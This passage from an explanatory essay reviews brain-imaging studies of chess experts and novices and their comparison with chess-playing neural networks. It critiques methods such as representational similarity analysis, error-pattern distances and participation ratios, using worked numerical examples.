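The two groups' results agree better in the parahippocampal region, which includes the part of the collateral sulci that Bilalić and colleagues linked to patterns. Bartlett and colleagues measured these changes in signal in the left parahippocampal gyrus:

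| Board | Masters | Less skilled players |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.27% | 0.06% |
| Random | 0.18% | 0.16% |

The masters' advantage in recalling real positions follows the same pattern. In the left parietal cortex, however, their response was larger on random boards (0.99%) than on normal ones (0.65%). Bartlett and colleagues attribute this to a deliberate search for groups. *The temporo-parietal junction contributes to global gestalt perception* reports that a region on the right side of the brain was more active in experts than in novices for chess boards but not for faces.

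*Neural correlates of chess expertise* (Williams, Palace and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 imaging studies and concludes that experts show more activity in the fusiform gyrus, which contains the face area. But it covers only papers found in a single database and published between January 2014 and May 2024. It therefore leaves out the 2010 and 2011 studies, including the contrary result, and can't settle the dispute.

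Many of the 18 studies scanned players at rest, without a chess task. Such scans can show differences in brain structure or in how activity in different regions rises and falls together, but not what a player perceives on a board. Comparing experts with non-experts also can't rule out that some of the differences existed before the experts learned to play, although Williams and colleagues write that chess expertise leads to changes in the brain.

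### Comparing tables of differences

The responses of a brain region and a network layer cannot be compared directly, because one is measured in voxels and the other in unit activations. *Representational similarity analysis* instead compares which boards produce similar responses in each system. For each system, the researcher measures how different the responses to every pair of boards are and enters the results in a table, then correlates the two tables.

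Suppose White can force checkmate on boards A and B (an invented example). Boards A′ and B′ look almost the same, but one moved pawn spoils the mate. In the table, 0 means no difference and 1 a large one:

| Pair of boards | Difference in a brain region's response | Difference in checkmate status | Difference in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B′ | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
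| A′ and B | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| A′ and B′ | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| B and B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The brain region's column has a correlation of 0.98 with checkmate status and −0.62 with appearance. The region therefore groups boards by whether there is a mate, even though the boards in each group look different. With 40 boards, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. A researcher can add a column for a network layer's differences and correlate it with the brain region's column.

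### Experts, novices and two joined networks

Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2024) studied both brains and networks in *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*. AlphaZero receives each piece's location as input, whereas a person has to see the board. The researchers therefore trained a vision network to turn pictures of boards into piece locations and joined it to a publicly available AlphaZero-type network, which had learned from labelled examples rather than self-play.

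Researchers ran 5,000 pictures through the joined network and made a table of differences for every layer. They modelled each layer's table as a weighted sum of three other tables, which recorded differences in pixels, number of pieces and Stockfish's evaluation. The early layers mainly reflected visual details, and later layers increasingly reflected the evaluation.

In the human part of the study, 20 experts and 13 novices saw 40 boards in a brain scanner and judged which of two consecutive boards was strategically better. The researchers trained simple classifiers, similar to linear probes, to identify properties of a board from the activity in each brain region. In experts, regions at the back of the brain mainly contained visual information, regions further forward contained strategic information, and regions in between contained information about the type of checkmate.

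Costantino and colleagues conclude that people and networks process chess information similarly. But the order in which the network processes it is partly a result of how they built the network. They trained the vision network separately and put it first, so the pixels had to matter most in the early layers. The last layers they examined belong to the value output, which estimates who will win, so their resemblance to Stockfish's evaluation is unsurprising. The gradual change between the two ends is more informative, but McGrath and colleagues had already found something similar by probing AlphaZero layer by layer.

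The human order describes where information is found in the brain, not when it arrives. Information can travel both forwards and backwards in the brain, and fMRI is too slow to show which region had it first. The study also tested the two systems for different properties, using Stockfish's evaluation for the network and types of checkmate for the brain. The paper doesn't correlate any layer's table with a brain region's table, although the method allows it. Its claim of similarity is based on two separate analyses that produced orders of the same general kind.

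### Could accuracy alone explain the match in errors?

Costantino and colleagues compared the mistakes of people and networks directly. They recorded which of the 40 boards experts and novices got wrong in an online task, and which ones Leela and the chess network from the first analysis got wrong. Leela had been almost perfect on the larger set of 5,000 boards, while the other network had been right 58% of the time. The experts' pattern of errors was closer to Leela's, and the novices' was closer to the weaker network's.

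The measure was Euclidean distance, which depends on how many errors each player makes as well as where they occur. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a mistake as 0, the squared distance between two players is the number of boards that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose Leela solves 38 of the 40 boards and the weaker network solves 23, and everyone's mistakes fall on boards at random. The expected numbers of disagreements are:

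| Human player | With Leela | With the weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who solves 34 boards | 7.4 | 17.9 |
| Novice who solves 24 boards | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| Novice who solves 12 boards | 27.2 | 21.2 |

The expert is much closer to Leela even though their mistakes have nothing in common, so accuracy alone can explain the experts' result. The paper doesn't give the novices' accuracy. If they solved fewer than half the boards, as in the last row, accuracy can explain their result too. If they solved more than half, accuracy alone would have put them closer to Leela, and a closer match with the weaker network would be evidence of shared errors.

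A fairer measure would subtract the agreement expected by chance:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the first row, the expert and Leela would agree on 32.6 boards (81.5%) by chance alone. If they actually agreed on 34 boards (85%), the score would be (0.85 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Even with this correction for chance, two network mistakes on 40 boards are very few to compare with human mistakes.

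Costantino and colleagues suggest that long training without human labels may be essential for a network to behave like an expert. But Leela is also much stronger than the other network. To separate the effects of training method and strength, researchers would need a network that learned from labelled examples and played as well as Leela.

### Checkmate and strategy in experts' brains

A larger study from the same laboratory focused on people. In *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025) scanned 20 experts rated 1800 or higher and 20 novices who knew the rules and could recognise checkmate. The 40 boards came in pairs that looked almost identical, but one board in each pair contained a checkmate and on the other a single pawn prevented it.

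The researchers correlated each brain region's table with three others. The first separated checkmates from non-checkmates, the second grouped the boards by strategy, such as a mate with queen and rook or with knight and bishop, and the third recorded which boards were visual partners. Experts had higher correlations than novices for checkmate and strategy, including in parietal areas, intermediate visual areas and parts of the frontal lobe. The two groups did not differ significantly in their correlations for visual partners.

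The result for checkmate is impressive because the boards in each pair look so similar, but the players' responses may explain some of it. Lichess' *Science of Chess* explains that players saw each board for 2.5 seconds and pressed a button if they thought it was better for White than the previous one. The experts' preferences closely followed the division between checkmates and non-checkmates, while the novices' showed no clear order, so experts would have pressed the button more often for checkmates. The statistical model in the 2025 paper had no separate term for button presses, so the difference in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, could be partly due to pressing the button.

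This objection applies less to the strategy result, because the experts' preferences did not follow the strategy groups. But boards in the same strategy group often share important pieces. Costantino and colleagues acknowledge that this category has a visual component, so experts' brains may partly be distinguishing pieces rather than plans.

### What fewer dimensions mean

The study also measured how many dimensions each region's responses occupied. The researchers first found the independent directions in which a region's responses to the 40 boards varied, of which there can be at most 39. They then calculated the *participation ratio* from the variance λ along each direction:

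participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If four directions have variances of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. If the variances are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the ratio is 4² / (9 + 1) = 1.6. Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with human games using rank, which would be 2 in the second case. The participation ratio is lower because, unlike rank, it gives less weight to directions with little variance.

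Experts had significantly lower ratios than novices in most brain regions. Costantino and colleagues conclude that experts compress information into fewer, more efficient dimensions, which they say fits chunking and template theory.

The ratio can also fall without any compression. If the first of four equal variances grows from 1 to 5 and the others stay the same, the ratio drops from 4 to 8² / 28, or about 2.3. A strong signal for checkmate in experts' brains could have this effect. Noise raises the ratio. Adding a variance of 1 in every direction to variances of 3, 1, 0 and 0 gives 4, 2, 1 and 1, and raises the ratio from 1.6 to 2.9. If novices respond less consistently than experts to the same board, they could have higher ratios even if the underlying information had the same number of dimensions.

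Expertise may not reduce the dimensionality of neural activity in every task. *Effective learning is accompanied by high-dimensional and efficient representations of neural activity* (2021) links better learning to higher-dimensional activity in people learning about unfamiliar objects. In *The Double Take of Expertise*, Bilalić argues that experts use more brain areas than novices. This is compatible with lower-dimensional activity, because a region can be involved in a task while its responses vary in only a few directions.

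### The missing network comparison

The claim about networks appeared again in May 2025, in *The effects of learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, a conference abstract by Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2025) on a study of 20 experts and 20 novices. They report a "striking similarity in information processing" between people and networks, but give no figures. The 2025 paper on dimensions does not compare people with networks.

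A longer preprint, *Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain*, followed in November 2025. Its abstract describes a shift in experts from surface features to relations between pieces, a more compact code that keeps the details needed for evaluation, and a greater role for frontal and parietal regions. Neither the abstract nor Lichess' long account of the preprint mentions networks, although Lichess' account leaves out some of the more technical analyses. The lack of any mention isn't evidence that the comparison failed, since the researchers may have chosen to concentrate on the brain. But the published evidence that chess networks match experts' brains still comes mainly from the short 2024 paper.

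### Shared order and shared procedure

Almost any system that starts with a picture of a board and ends with a judgement about it will process appearance before strategy. If an engineer connected the 2024 vision network to a textbook minimax program, the first stages would reflect pixels, the next the pieces, and the last the evaluation. This order would match the one in experts' brains, even though the program examined every legal move. The order therefore doesn't show whether a player or a network recognises patterns, searches selectively or does both.

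Even a closer match between the tables would not show what procedure produced them, just as the probes' success with mate threats did not show the procedure behind it. Two systems that perfectly separated the 40 boards by checkmate would have identical checkmate tables, even if they detected the mate in different ways. Research on image recognition gives another reason for caution. A preprint that Costantino shared in September 2025 reports that networks match brain responses to images because both are sensitive to texture-like local details, not because they recognise objects in the same way.

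Similarity tables are better suited to comparing information. If experts' brains distinguished two kinds of position and a network's layers did not, the network would probably lack something that experts perceive, or represent it much more weakly. To look for such differences, researchers could correlate each layer's table with each brain region's table for the same 40 boards, after removing the similarities that pixels, pieces and checkmate labels explain. They would also need an untrained network as a control, as in the probing studies.

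Even this comparison would not isolate a player's first glance. Each board was visible for 2.5 seconds, during which an expert could start calculating, and the scanner combines the activity from the whole period. Showing each board for a fraction of a second would help, but players might keep calculating from memory after it disappeared, so researchers would also have to interrupt them with another image or task.
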